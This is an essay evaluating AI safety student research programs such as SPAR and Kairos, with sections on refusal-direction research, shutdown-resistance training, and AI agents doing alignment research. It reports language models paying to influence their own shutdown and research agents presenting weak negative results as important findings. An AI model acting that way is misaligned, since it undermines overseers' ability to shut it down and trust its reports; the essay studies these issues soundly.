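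An early SPAR team, mentored by Nina Rimsky, studied what happens inside a chat model when it refuses a harmful request. For their first report, *Refusal mechanisms*, they wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions that differed only in the object the user wanted to make, and gave them to one small Llama 2 model. They then copied parts of the model's internal activity from a harmful request into a harmless one. Copying the output of just six components could make the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. The team described these results as preliminary and not a full account of how refusal works.

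The project grew into *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a paper at the main NeurIPS conference in 2024. It reports that refusal depends on a single direction, or pattern in the model's internal activity, in 13 openly available chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. This mattered for safety because it suggested that refusal training is fragile. An ICML workshop had also accepted the work by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), so a program could truthfully claim acceptances at both conferences for one finding.

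Other researchers have since used the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. The agents' methods combined safety training with edits to this direction.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) challenges this finding, describing four distinct directions that produce different styles of refusal. A reader had raised a similar doubt in a comment on the SPAR team's first report. The team had averaged six components into one direction, and the reader suspected that they represented related but different kinds of harmfulness. By publishing early, the team had received a relevant criticism with little effort.

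SPAR deserves credit for starting this work, but not for all of it. The final paper had seven authors, including the established interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee. The first report covered one model in detail, and much of the finding's importance comes from later tests on 13 models.

In the other project, the main idea came before the student joined. Elliott Thornley of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute was already working on how to stop AI agents from resisting shutdown, and had proposed training them to have no preference about how long they keep running. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward function called DReST that is meant to do this.

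DReST reduces an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. Suppose an agent can collect coins in either a short run or a long one. If it always chooses the long run, it gets less and less reward for the same number of coins. It gets more reward by varying the length and collecting as many coins as it can each time. The researchers call an agent Neutral if it chooses randomly between lengths, and Useful if it pursues its goal effectively whatever the length. Thornley and colleagues first tested this on simple agents moving around small grids.

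For spring 2025, SPAR listed Thornley as the mentor of one mentee, Harry Garland, on a project called "Using RL to train shutdownable agents." A paper by Cullen, Garland and colleagues, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, followed in April 2026, fourteen months after that round began. It applied DReST to larger neural networks and to language models. In situations they had not met in training, agents trained with DReST were 11 or 18 percent more Useful than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm.

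Cullen and colleagues also let two language models pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, without and with DReST | Share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice, without and with DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

The average probability is more informative than the right-hand column, where the method looks almost perfect, because a small drop in probability can be enough to move a choice out of first place. After the training, Qwen would still pay to influence its shutdown about three times in ten. This is an encouraging early result for a safety method, but the method is still far too unreliable for developers to depend on.

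Garland is the second of the six authors. Four of the others, including Thornley, had worked on the 2024 paper. The first author, Carissa Cullen, was also new but was not among SPAR's spring 2025 mentees. Garland joined a research program that already had a theory, a training method and ways to measure success. The author list does not show who ran which experiments.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* is too recent for anyone to judge its influence. *ShutdownMod*, an October 2026 paper on evaluating how models respond to shutdown, cites it, so people working on the same problem know about it, but the citation alone does not show that they rely on its result. ICLR's 2026 website lists *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, but the entry does not show whether it was part of the main conference or a workshop.

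AI Safety Hub's team on deception had a similar advantage, since its supervisor had already helped write the definition that the participants tested. All three projects are well known because they succeeded, so they are not evidence of how often student projects lead to useful work. They do suggest that it helps to start from a mentor's existing theory, as two of the teams did, and to gain experienced coauthors and continue well beyond a single round, as the two SPAR projects did.

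### Why might student projects be useful?

Many alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them. The Berkeley students who started SPAR argued in 2023 that many potential mentors had projects ready to implement and would benefit from a team of students. Chen and colleagues, who want to automate this work, also write that progress on fixing known alignment failures still depends on the scarce time of human researchers, who have to propose a method, run the experiment and check that the fix works in other situations.

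Mentors' behavior gives some support to this argument. SPAR does not pay them, yet Stefan Heimersheim led three of the projects on the spring 2025 list, and five others each led or co-led two. Some may mainly enjoy teaching, but SPAR also says that many mentors invite mentees back for further projects or hire them, which would be strange if the work were usually worthless.

Three months can be long enough to answer a narrow question. One of Heimersheim's projects studied whether language models need LayerNorm, a standard component that keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Either answer would be useful to other researchers. Another team tried to estimate the cost of hacking an AI chip, and a third reviewed the state of advanced AI development in China. Collecting facts like these takes many hours but seldom requires a brilliant idea, so a student can do much of the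 work and an expert can check it.

Students also let a mentor try ideas that will probably fail. Researchers with limited time have to focus on their most promising projects. If a student team takes on an idea with a one-in-ten chance of success, the mentor risks a few hours a week instead of months of full-time work. A few successes could justify the time spent on many projects, although the average project would look disappointing.

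### Why might they not be?

Some organizers in the 13-group guide doubted the value of student research projects, and there are reasons to take their doubts seriously. A beginner may spend most of a three-month project learning the tools and finish just as interesting results start to appear. And if the mentor could have run the experiment in less time than it took to explain it, the field gains a paper but loses some of its best researchers' time.

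Errors are a more serious problem because they can go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks whose results people find hard to judge, so work can look convincing and still contain a critical mistake. The paper is about AI agents, but its argument partly applies to students. A mentor who sees a team for an hour a week reads summaries and graphs, not every line of code. Experienced authors and reviewers can miss such mistakes too, as they did with the shortened stories in the RLHF paper.

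A student's mistake usually does less damage. Bowkis and colleagues worry that developers could wrongly conclude from a whole program of automated research that a powerful system is safe. Few people would draw that conclusion from one SPAR report. But a wrong result can still waste other people's time, and the more projects a program runs, the harder it is for experts to read them all.

Students also have strong reasons to publish whatever they find, since a first paper can help them get a job. A team that wants a paper by the end of the semester may choose a safe question, stop looking for bugs once the results seem good, or present a failed experiment as a discovery. SPAR reduces this pressure by requiring reports instead of a paper, since a team can write an honest report even if its idea failed. But SPAR still uses publications to attract applicants, so mentees may arrive expecting to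 publish.

These objections are strongest when the mentor gives a team a question and then pays little attention, and weaker when the project is part of the mentor's own research, because the mentor then needs the results to be right. In the shutdown project, for example, errors in the experiments would have weakened Thornley's proposal, so he had a personal reason to check them.

### A warning from mass-produced papers

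In December 2025, *Artificial intelligence research has a slop problem, academics say* reported that Kevin Zhu claimed to have written 113 papers on AI that year and expected to present 89 of them at a single leading conference. Zhu had recently finished a bachelor's degree in computer science at Berkeley and was running Algoverse, a research and mentoring company for high-school students, many of whom were his coauthors.

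According to Futurism, the company's program is also for college students. Each student pays $3,325 for a 12-week online course and is expected to submit work to AI conferences. Hany Farid, who teaches at Berkeley, started the public argument when he wrote on LinkedIn, "I can't carefully read 100 technical papers a year." Writing 113 papers in a year works out to more than two a week.

Farid suspected the work was "vibe coding," in which people let AI write software and barely check it. Zhu defended his role. Briefly's summary of the December report quotes him as saying that he at least helped review the methods and experimental design in proposals, and read and commented on full drafts before submission. Even if he did all this for every paper, he would have had only a few days for each, and many readers expect more of an author.

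Algoverse (2025) had announced in October that NeurIPS had accepted 60 "unique" papers by 230 of its students, with more expected. This averages about four students per paper, close to the average size of a SPAR team. The word "unique" suggests that some papers were accepted more than once, as the refusal paper was, so 89 presentations could represent fewer than 89 papers. None of these numbers measures whether the findings were correct or anyone used them.

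Algoverse differs from student-organized programs in ways that affect quality. It sells its course partly on the hope of a conference paper, so it has a financial reason to produce many papers. Kairos relies on grants, and campus groups rely mostly on volunteers. SPAR's projects come from dozens of researchers, each responsible for a small team, while one person at Algoverse claimed a part in more than 100 papers.

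But student-organized programs could have the same problem. SPAR also gives many beginners only about three months. *SPAR Spring 2026* calls the spring 2026 round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship so far. If Kairos came to judge SPAR mainly by its number of papers, mentors would have more reason to submit weak work for review, and some of it would probably be accepted by luck.

Following a random sample of projects for a year or two would be more informative than listing successful papers, because the sample would include failures. Someone outside the program could read each result, run the code, and check whether other researchers had built on it. Thirty projects would be few enough to read carefully. If 15 of them proved useful, the true share for the whole program would probably be between a third and two-thirds.

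### Could AI agents do the work instead?

The case for student labor is weaker if a mentor with a good idea can give it to an AI agent instead. Agents now do well on alignment problems that researchers already know how to measure, but they have done badly on open-ended research, where choosing the right experiment is part of the problem.

Chen and colleagues, who include researchers at Anthropic, studied research with measurable results. They used the company's model Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers and asked them to reduce ten faults, such as deception and agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, in smaller models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate program. It then shared the result with the other agents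 and tried again.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each test:

*fraction closed* = (*score* − *baseline*) / (*optimum* − *baseline*)

A method that raised a model's score from 60 to 80 out of 100 had closed half the gap. The researchers combined the test results using a geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero, so an agent had to improve on every test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general skills such as mathematics. For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

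For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. Each had already written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the processors or the literature survey. The researchers received $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

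The comparison favored the agents because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general skills and scored above zero. This is less surprising given that the humans could not correct mistakes after seeing a first result. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, and suggest that people choose or build the tests, let agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods.

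Students on a three-month project can run an experiment, see it fail and try something else, which the 28 researchers could not do. But Chen and colleagues gave 30 groups of agents a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the two sets performed about equally well. This result is less encouraging for programs in which mentors supply the ideas and students carry them out, because at least on problems with good tests, the agents needed neither a student to write the code nor an expert to suggest where to begin.

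Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions without a ready-made score. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The agent, which also used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model fees, more money for processors, and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had proposed sensible directions, similar to those the authors had taken. They then tested their own hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, rejected them, and presented the weak negative results as important findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

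The agents also responded badly to criticism. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and noticed many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the experiments. A second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems when Kirgis and colleagues tried it on one of the questions. The evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, so their findings could soon be out of date.

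Inexperienced students make many of the same mistakes as the agents. They may give up on a good idea after one small test, or keep working on a bad one because they have already spent weeks on it. In a mentored project, the mentor can tell them to collect more data or start again. The agents had no human mentor, so Kirgis and colleagues cannot say whether two hours of expert advice a week would have made their papers sound. Such advice might help an agent as much as a student, or the agent might add another caveat to the paper without fixing the problem.

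Neither study included supervised students. Chen and colleagues compared agents with experienced people who worked alone and had one attempt. Kirgis and colleagues judged the agents' work by the standard of a strong conference paper, which a typical SPAR project might not meet either. It is therefore unknown whether a mentor would get better research from four students, from agents, or from students who use agents.

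The student work most at risk of being automated by AI agents is probably coding a mentor's idea and testing it on an existing benchmark. Agents have more trouble when no benchmark exists, and Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures often lack one. In spring 2025, several SPAR teams were building benchmarks for such failures, including one for collusion between AI agents that bargain with each other. Students could keep doing this work even if agents took over most of the coding. But they would need to judge whether a benchmark measures the right thing, and many beginners will need a mentor's help with that.

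SPAR is now large enough to compare students with AI agents directly. Mentors could propose pairs of similar projects, and a coin toss would decide which one goes to students and which to agents. Mentors would spend the same number of hours supervising each, and researchers would grade the results without knowing who had done the work. Twenty pairs would take up less than a third of a round the size of spring 2026's.

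## Do they train and screen future researchers well?

Former participants in these programs do get jobs in AI safety, but the programs have not published evidence of how many would have got such jobs anyway. A count of jobs also cannot show whether a program made people better researchers (training) or identified people who were already good (screening).

### Why job placements are ambiguous

The share of participants who later get research jobs doesn't show how much a program helped them. Suppose two programs each take 100 people and later report that 30 of them have research jobs. The first admitted mostly beginners. Only ten of its participants would have found such a job anyway, and the program taught another 20 what they needed to know. The second happened to admit 30 people who were already good enough, and it changed nobody's prospects.

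Programs can count the participants who got jobs, but an evaluator has to estimate how many would have got them without the program by looking at similar people who did not take part.

The second program might still be useful. An employer cannot try out every applicant for three months, so a mentor who has worked with one for that long can save the employer time and perhaps prevent a bad hire. But if the employer would otherwise have hired someone else, the gain is only the difference between the two candidates. If employers are simply impressed by the program's name, there may be no gain, because the participant gets a job that would have gone to an equally good applicant.

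### Eighty people in full-time roles

In 2026 Kairos reported finding around 80 people who had taken full-time roles in core AI safety organizations after participating in its programs. Kairos had an AI agent search for what past participants were doing. For each person the agent found, staff then confirmed the job and decided whether the employer was committed to AI safety or AI policy, which Kairos calls a relatively high bar.

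Such checks remove people the agent included by mistake, but they do not find people it missed, such as those with little information online. The strict definition of an employer also excludes anyone doing relevant work elsewhere. So Kairos is probably right that the estimate is a conservative count of people in AI safety jobs.

The count is less informative about research. It covers all of Kairos's programs, including the Pathfinder Fellowship for organizers of university groups, and Kairos does not say how many of the 80 came through SPAR or how many do research. Some may run events or manage organizations.

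Kairos had trained more than 1,000 people by 2026, according to its job advertisement *Head of SPAR*. Eighty out of 1,000 is 8 percent, but many of the 1,000 had little time to find a job. Kairos put the total at just over 600 in autumn 2025, so about 400 joined later. If the 600 included the 309 SPAR mentees whose projects were then under way, only about 300 had finished a program by then. If all 80 came from those 300, the placement rate would be about 27 percent. Some participants were also still at university and not looking for full-time work. However, the rate could be below 8 percent if Kairos also searched the records of SPAR rounds from before it took over, because the 1,000 would not include those participants.

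Kairos believes that its programs were the main cause of a large fraction of these careers. It points out that many of the 80 had done no other AI safety program and that it surveys participants before and after each program. The lack of other programs is some evidence that Kairos introduced people to the field, but someone who joined SPAR first might have joined MARS or a campus project if SPAR had turned them down. The surveys can measure how participants changed during a program, but not how much similar people changed over the same months, when AI safety was often in the news.

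Other programs have published no better evidence. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, by an evaluation specialist with no stake in the programs, audited 17 of them, including SPAR, MATS, MARS, LASR Labs and Apart Research. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Programs or their funders may have made such comparisons privately.

The audit also included AI Safety Camp, one of the closest comparisons for SPAR because its teams work part-time and online. Unlike most programs, it has had outsiders assess its impact. Independent evaluators are less likely to flatter a program, but without a comparison group they still have to rely largely on what former participants did next and what those participants think would have happened otherwise.

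### Is the path to useful work getting shorter?

When Kairos started, it estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to do useful work. Kairos now puts this at around five to nine months and has decided to invest more in people early in their careers. It thinks participants progress faster mainly because they feel more urgency. Some have dropped out of university to work on AI safety, and others have left well-paid jobs to study it intensively.

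The estimate covers only a small part of each program, which Kairos says might be the top 10 percent of SPAR participants and the top 30 percent of Pathfinder fellows. In a SPAR round of 400 people, the other 360 could take years to start working in AI safety, or never do so, without affecting the estimate. Kairos does not explain when it picks the top group. If it does so after seeing who found work quickly, the short time is partly a result of how it chose the people.

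A new program's data can also understate how long people take to find useful work. Kairos launched in October 2024, so its data couldn't include anyone who needed three years by 2026. If half of a group takes six months and the other half takes two years, an evaluator checking after one year would see only the fast half and report an average of six months instead of the true 15.

Kairos says that many more people are moving quickly than when it began this kind of work. It could check this over equal periods by reporting what share of each round's top group found relevant work within nine months, using a list made when the round ended. A rise in that share would probably reflect a real change, but not necessarily better training. People who quit a degree because they think the danger is urgent will start work sooner even if the program taught them nothing, and employers may also be hiring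 faster.

### How much does one project reveal about a person?

The Berkeley organizers hoped that project results would show who had the potential to do alignment research. How well this works depends on how often strong participants have bad projects and how often weaker ones have good projects. Nobody has published those rates for SPAR, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 10 percent of mentees will become strong researchers. Of these, 70 percent do well on their project, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. In a group of 1,000, the results would be:

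| | Did well | Did poorly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will become strong researchers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Will not | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Of the 250 people who did well, 70 will become strong researchers, so a good result raises a person's chance from 10 to 28 percent. Of the 750 who did poorly, 30 will, so a poor result lowers it to 4 percent.

This is enough to help a mentor decide whom to interview, but much too little for a final judgment, because 72 percent of the mentees who did well will not become strong researchers. A field that kept only the mentees who did well would also lose 30 of its 100 best people.

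A second project helps a lot. If the two results are independent, two good ones raise the chance to about 58 percent. Someone who does poorly and then does well ends up at about 13 percent, slightly above where they started. This supports letting people try again with a different mentor, at least when a place costs little.

A reader commenting on SPAR's account of the first Berkeley round similarly warned that evaluations of new researchers are noisy. The reader was especially reluctant to treat bad results as a sign of low potential. The reader thought good results might be more reliable, though people can be lucky or have collaborators who do most of the work.

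Projects and mentors also vary, and this matters most for failures, as a change to the example shows. Suppose half of the projects are sound and half have a serious flaw, such as a question nobody could answer in three months. On sound projects, 90 percent of the future strong researchers and 25 percent of the others do well. On flawed projects, 50 percent and 15 percent do. The averages are still 70 and 20 percent.

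| | Chance after a good result | Chance after a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound project | 29% | 1.5% |
| Flawed project | 27% | 6% |

A good result means almost the same whether the project was sound or flawed. A poor result nearly rules a person out if the project was sound, but leaves them with four times the chance if it was flawed. An employer who sees only that a project failed cannot tell which kind it was, but the mentor often can. A short note from the mentor on what went wrong may be more useful than the report. Some mentors will blame the mentee for a bad question the mentor chose, so it would help to ask the mentee as well.

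Researchers' careers give some support to the warning about noise. *Evaluations of new AI safety researchers can be noisy*, an essay by a researcher who had worked at several AI safety organizations, argues that applications contain little information and that people who do badly in one role may do well in a similar one. One researcher commented that they had been fairly mediocre in three AI safety internships before finding that interpretability suited them. Another said they lower their opinion of someone only mildly when that person does badly in a different job. All of these people were established by the time they wrote, so their stories show that an early bad evaluation can be wrong, but not that it usually is.

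Participants also decide for themselves whether they suit the field, often on weaker evidence than a whole project. The essay's writer knew people who had given up on AI safety after MATS or another training program rejected them. Another commenter had mentored newcomers who lived far from other alignment researchers and had contact with the field only online. A few sentences of criticism had badly discouraged some of them, because they had little other feedback to weigh against it. Many SPAR mentees are in the same position, so SPAR should tell them that one failed project proves little about whether they suit the field.

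Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a shared database of program participants and job applicants, and hopes it will become the standard place to find people to hire or admit. Candidates must consent to being included, can see everything in their profile, and can leave at any time. The database could save employers from repeating one another's work. But if it includes ratings from mentors, a poor rating from one unlucky project could count against someone at every organization that uses the database. If each organization evaluated candidates independently, that person would have several chances to show that the first rating was wrong.

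### What do studies of undergraduate research show?

Universities have run research programs for undergraduates for decades, and a few evaluators have compared participants with similar students who did not take part. The best of these studies suggest that long, well-funded programs help students continue in science, but the evidence for short programs is weaker.

Selection is the main difficulty here too. The National Academies' *Undergraduate Research Experiences for STEM Students* (2017), a review of research programs in science and engineering, describes three ways selection can mislead evaluators. Motivated students are more likely to apply, faculty choose applicants they expect to succeed, and struggling students drop out before anyone measures the results. All three could affect SPAR. The review found few studies that could establish cause and effect, and most of the evidence came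 from students' own reports. Students' answers can depend on whether an experiment failed that week or on what they think the person asking wants to hear.

The longest follow-up, *Broadening participation* (Woodcock, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), followed 743 American undergraduates from 2005 to 2025. About half had joined RISE or MARC, two federal programs that prepared students from underrepresented groups for careers in biomedical research. The researchers matched them with students outside the programs on 11 characteristics, including grades, subject, background and intention to become a scientist. About twice as many participants as matched students earned a PhD.

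Matching cannot rule out unmeasured differences, such as persistence or having a parent who works in science, and it left some measured differences too. MARC students began with an average grade of 3.57, against 3.39 for their comparison group, and a stronger intention to do research. After Woodcock and colleagues adjusted for grades and intentions, participants in the two programs combined still had about 2.1 times the comparison students' odds of earning a PhD, down from 2.3. A real effect is therefore likely, though it is probably somewhat smaller than the unadjusted figure.

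RISE and MARC also gave students far more than SPAR, which offers three months of part-time, unpaid work. They typically combined research under a faculty member with summer internships, travel to conferences, help with graduate school applications and direct financial support. A RISE program received around $600,000 a year for about 30 students, or about $20,000 each.

A University of Michigan trial of 1,280 students avoided the problem of matching by assigning students to the university's undergraduate research program at random. It measured whether they stayed at the university. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education studies for the US government, gave the trial its highest rating for research design in *Undergraduate Student-Faculty Research Partnerships Affect Student Retention* (2016).

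| Program and group | Outcome | Participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | earned a PhD by 2025 | 20% | 10% |
| MARC | earned a PhD by 2025 | 34% | 15% |
| Michigan, all students | left by autumn 1994 | 7% | 10% |
| Michigan, African American students | left by autumn 1994 | 10% | 18% |
| Michigan, white students | left by autumn 1994 | 3% | 6% |
| Michigan, Hispanic students | left by autumn 1994 | 12% | 11% |

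If the overall effect at Michigan is real, the program kept about one more student enrolled for every 33 who took part. The What Works Clearinghouse lists the overall difference as statistically significant, but it is borderline. If the two groups were equal in size, a gap of three percentage points would arise by chance slightly more than 5 percent of the time, and more often if they were unequal. The larger effect among African American students is more convincing. Staying at university is also very different from becoming a good researcher, so the trial is more useful to SPAR as an example of how to run a test than as a forecast of the result.

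Other studies of students in their first years of research have mixed results. CIC's *Early Exposure to Undergraduate Research Positively Impacts Later Academic Performance* (2023) summarizes a study that used survey data to construct a comparison group. Students who did research in their first year were more satisfied with college and had higher grades in their fourth year, but were no more likely to stay enrolled or to plan on graduate school. If SPAR's effects were similar, its participants might enjoy the program and do better in their classes without becoming more likely to choose a research career.

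Length may explain some of the difference. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact* compared students who had done one or two semesters of research, and students who had done at least three or the equivalent, with matched students who had done none. Both research groups finished their degrees sooner, but only the more experienced group reported being more likely to go to graduate school. The students were not matched on race or gender. Students who dislike research also tend to stop after a semester, so those who stay for three may have been likely to go to graduate school anyway. Still, a single SPAR round is at the short end of this range, and the study gives little reason to expect that one round would change someone's career.

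None of this research tested alignment programs, and SPAR could do better than its length suggests. Many of its mentees already have research experience, so they may only need an introduction to a new field and someone to vouch for them. AI safety employers also hire people without a PhD, so a participant can reach a job much sooner than a student in biomedicine. But these are reasons to expect good screening and useful contacts more than to expect much training.

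### How could Kairos measure its effect?

Kairos could start by searching for the current jobs of applicants it rejected, as its agent and staff have done for past participants. Comparing participants with all rejected applicants would overstate SPAR's effect, because mentors chose the people they thought were best. It would be fairer to compare the lowest-ranked applicant each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked applicant that mentor rejected.

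If a popular project had more than 200 applicants and four places, the fourth and fifth choices were probably almost equally good, so any large difference in what they did afterward would more likely be due to the program. With only five applicants, the fifth choice may have been plainly unsuitable, so an evaluator should leave out the least popular projects. One such pair from each project in the spring 2025, autumn 2025 and spring 2026 rounds would give at most 263 pairs. The study would need no new mentors and nobody would lose a place, but it would depend on mentors having recorded whom they nearly chose.

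A lottery would give a more reliable answer. The National Academies recommended lotteries for research programs with more applicants than places, and SPAR now has many times more applicants than it can accept. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) bases its finding on the random assignment of high-school students. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, the programs' selection committee still ranked the applicants. In two of the years, the researchers randomly assigned the highest-ranked students to one of three versions of the program, and the remaining students to either an online version or no program.

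SPAR could adapt this without taking away mentors' control. A mentor with four places might fill two with clear favorites, then name four more acceptable applicants. A random draw would pick two of them. The mentor would never have to work with someone they wanted to reject, and applicants could know the rules in advance.

With 130 mentors, the draw would produce 260 winners and 260 losers in one round. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group:

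*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the average success rate of the two groups and *d* is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. A study of this size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Suppose that 10 percent of the losers find research jobs in AI safety within a year. If SPAR raised this to 20 percent, the study would need about 204 people in each group, which one round could supply. If SPAR raised it only to 15 percent, the study would need 700 in each group, or about three rounds.

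Some losers would get into SPAR through another mentor, and others would join a different program. The evaluator should keep them in the losing group, because finding another place is part of what happens to applicants without the offer. Removing them would leave only the least successful losers and make SPAR look better than it is. If most losers found another place, the study would show that one more SPAR offer matters little, even if research programs as a whole matter a great deal.

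To separate training from screening, the evaluator would also have to measure skill. Before and after the round, winners and losers could do the same small research task, such as finding the flaw in an experiment and proposing a better one. Experts would grade the answers without knowing who had been in SPAR. If the winners improved more, SPAR had trained them. If they found more jobs but improved no more than the losers, SPAR's name or contacts had probably helped them get hired. Kairos would have to pay the losers for their time, or only the most enthusiastic would return for the second task.

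Screening can be tested without a lottery. Mentors could rate every mentee at the end of a round, and Kairos could keep those ratings private. Two years later, experts who had not seen the ratings would judge each person's research. If the highly rated mentees did no better than the others, the ratings would be useless to employers. The ratings would have to stay out of Talent Commons until the test was over, because a good rating can help someone get a job, and the job can then make them a better researcher.

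The main objection to comparing applicants near the cut-off is that they may account for little of the program's impact. Kairos expects most of its impact to come from a few exceptional people, and no mentor would let a lottery decide whether to admit them. SPAR might help its strongest participants much more than those it barely admitted, or much less if exceptional people would succeed anywhere. Kairos could still learn something about its strongest mentees by randomly varying the help they get. It already plans to hire research managers and probably cannot give one to every team at once, so it could choose the first teams by lot and see whose members do better research a year later.

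## Is more student research the best use of mentors and money?

Counting only the research it produces, a SPAR round is worth its mentors' time if an average hour of a mentee's work is worth at least about a sixth of an hour of the mentor's own. Some projects probably meet that standard, though many probably don't. A lack of money used to seriously limit growth, but since Kairos raised $50 million in 2026, experienced people have probably become scarcer than money.

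### How much mentor time does a round use?

Kairos says that SPAR has more than 130 mentors and 400 mentees in a round. If 130 mentors each work two to ten hours a week for 13 weeks, they give 3,380 to 16,900 hours, or roughly 1.6 to 8 years of full-time work. In another call, SPAR told mentors to expect up to 15 hours a week, which would raise the maximum to about 12 years. If the 400 mentees each work five to 20 hours a week over the same 13 weeks, they give 26,000 to 104,000 hours, or 12.5 to 50 years.

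Suppose that every hour of mentoring takes an hour away from the mentor's own research. Let *M* be the total mentor hours, *S* the total mentee hours, and *v* the average value of a mentee's hour as a fraction of a mentor's. The round produces more research than it costs if:

*v* > *M* / *S*

The table shows the smallest *v* that would be enough.

| | Mentors give 2 hours a week | Mentors give 6 | Mentors give 10 |
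|---|---|---|---|
| Mentees give 5 hours a week | 13% | 39% | 65% |
| Mentees give 12.5 | 5% | 16% | 26% |
| Mentees give 20 | 3% | 10% | 16% |

In the middle case, mentees break even if they take about six times as long as their mentor would. This is harder than it sounds because *v* is an average over everything mentees do, including learning the tools and pursuing ideas that fail. If only a third of their hours go into work that other researchers can use, each of those hours has to be worth 47 percent of a mentor's hour, which is very good for a beginner.

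The estimate also leaves out the time mentors spend choosing their teams. The most popular project in autumn 2025 received 249 applications. Reading them at five minutes each would take about 21 hours, compared with the 26 hours a mentor spends supervising at two hours a week. On the other hand, some mentors would not have spent all their mentoring hours on research otherwise. If only half of those hours would have gone to research, every figure in the table falls by half.

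An hour of mentoring from a senior researcher at an AI company is also much harder to replace than an hour from a doctoral student. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, concludes that there are plenty of young technical researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. Senior researchers should probably take on students mainly for work they already want done, as Thornley did with the shutdown project.

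Junior mentors may gain experience managing research even from a project that fails. *SPAR Spring 2026* lists this experience among the benefits to mentors, and the review found research managers particularly difficult to hire. That benefit isn't counted in a calculation of research output, but it could justify some projects that don't break even.

### What will the $50 million pay for?

SPAR's early grant funding came to less than half a percent of Kairos's new grant. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed a grant of $189,350 to SPAR. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money, lists one of $13,300 and describes it in nearly the same words. The reason for the difference isn't given in either record. The two may be separate grants totaling $202,650, or records of a single grant, in which case SPAR received less.

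Kairos later received larger grants, mostly for other work. *Open Philanthropy's Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records $886,285 for advising, workshops, residencies and mentorship for student groups. *Longterm Wiki's Grant* lists another $195,000 in general support in June 2025. Open Philanthropy also closed its own funding program for university groups and gave most of that work to Kairos, so Kairos passes some of its money on to campus clubs.

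The $50 million from Coefficient Giving is for two years and covers far more than SPAR. Kairos also plans to expand its support for student groups, run more in-person workshops, start an incubator for new organizations in early 2027, and set up a special projects team with a large budget. It also has to pay its staff, which it expects to reach 18 people by the end of 2026. Dividing $50 million by the number of SPAR mentees would therefore greatly overstate the cost per mentee. Kairos has not said how it will divide the money.

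Kairos has decided to economize less on SPAR's costs, such as computing. The limit of $30,000 per project is already generous. If all 137 projects on the spring 2026 list had received the full amount, the grants would have totaled about $4.1 million. More computing would let teams run larger experiments, but it would not help a team that has chosen a bad question.

The research managers Kairos plans to hire could help with that. According to its job advertisement, Kairos expects the head of SPAR to be managing at least two people within a year. Two full-time managers could give about 40 teams two hours a week each, which would cover less than a third of the spring 2026 list. Covering every team would take seven managers. If Kairos paid them the $105,000 to $145,000 it offers generalist staff outside the most expensive cities, their salaries would total about $700,000 to $1 million a year.

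Kairos can afford research managers but may struggle to find them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager doesn't need to be an outstanding researcher, so SPAR could recruit former mentees who are organized and good at spotting trouble. If a manager took over the weekly progress checks, the mentor could spend those hours on the science.

Kairos is also considering stipends for mentors, mentees or both, and a third round each year. Paying 130 mentors the $30 an hour that MARS offered would cost between $100,000 and $500,000 a round. That rate might persuade a graduate student to give more time, but it would hardly influence a researcher on an AI company's salary. A third round of the same size would require 50% more mentor time each year, mostly from the people SPAR already asks.

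### Does the field need more researchers?

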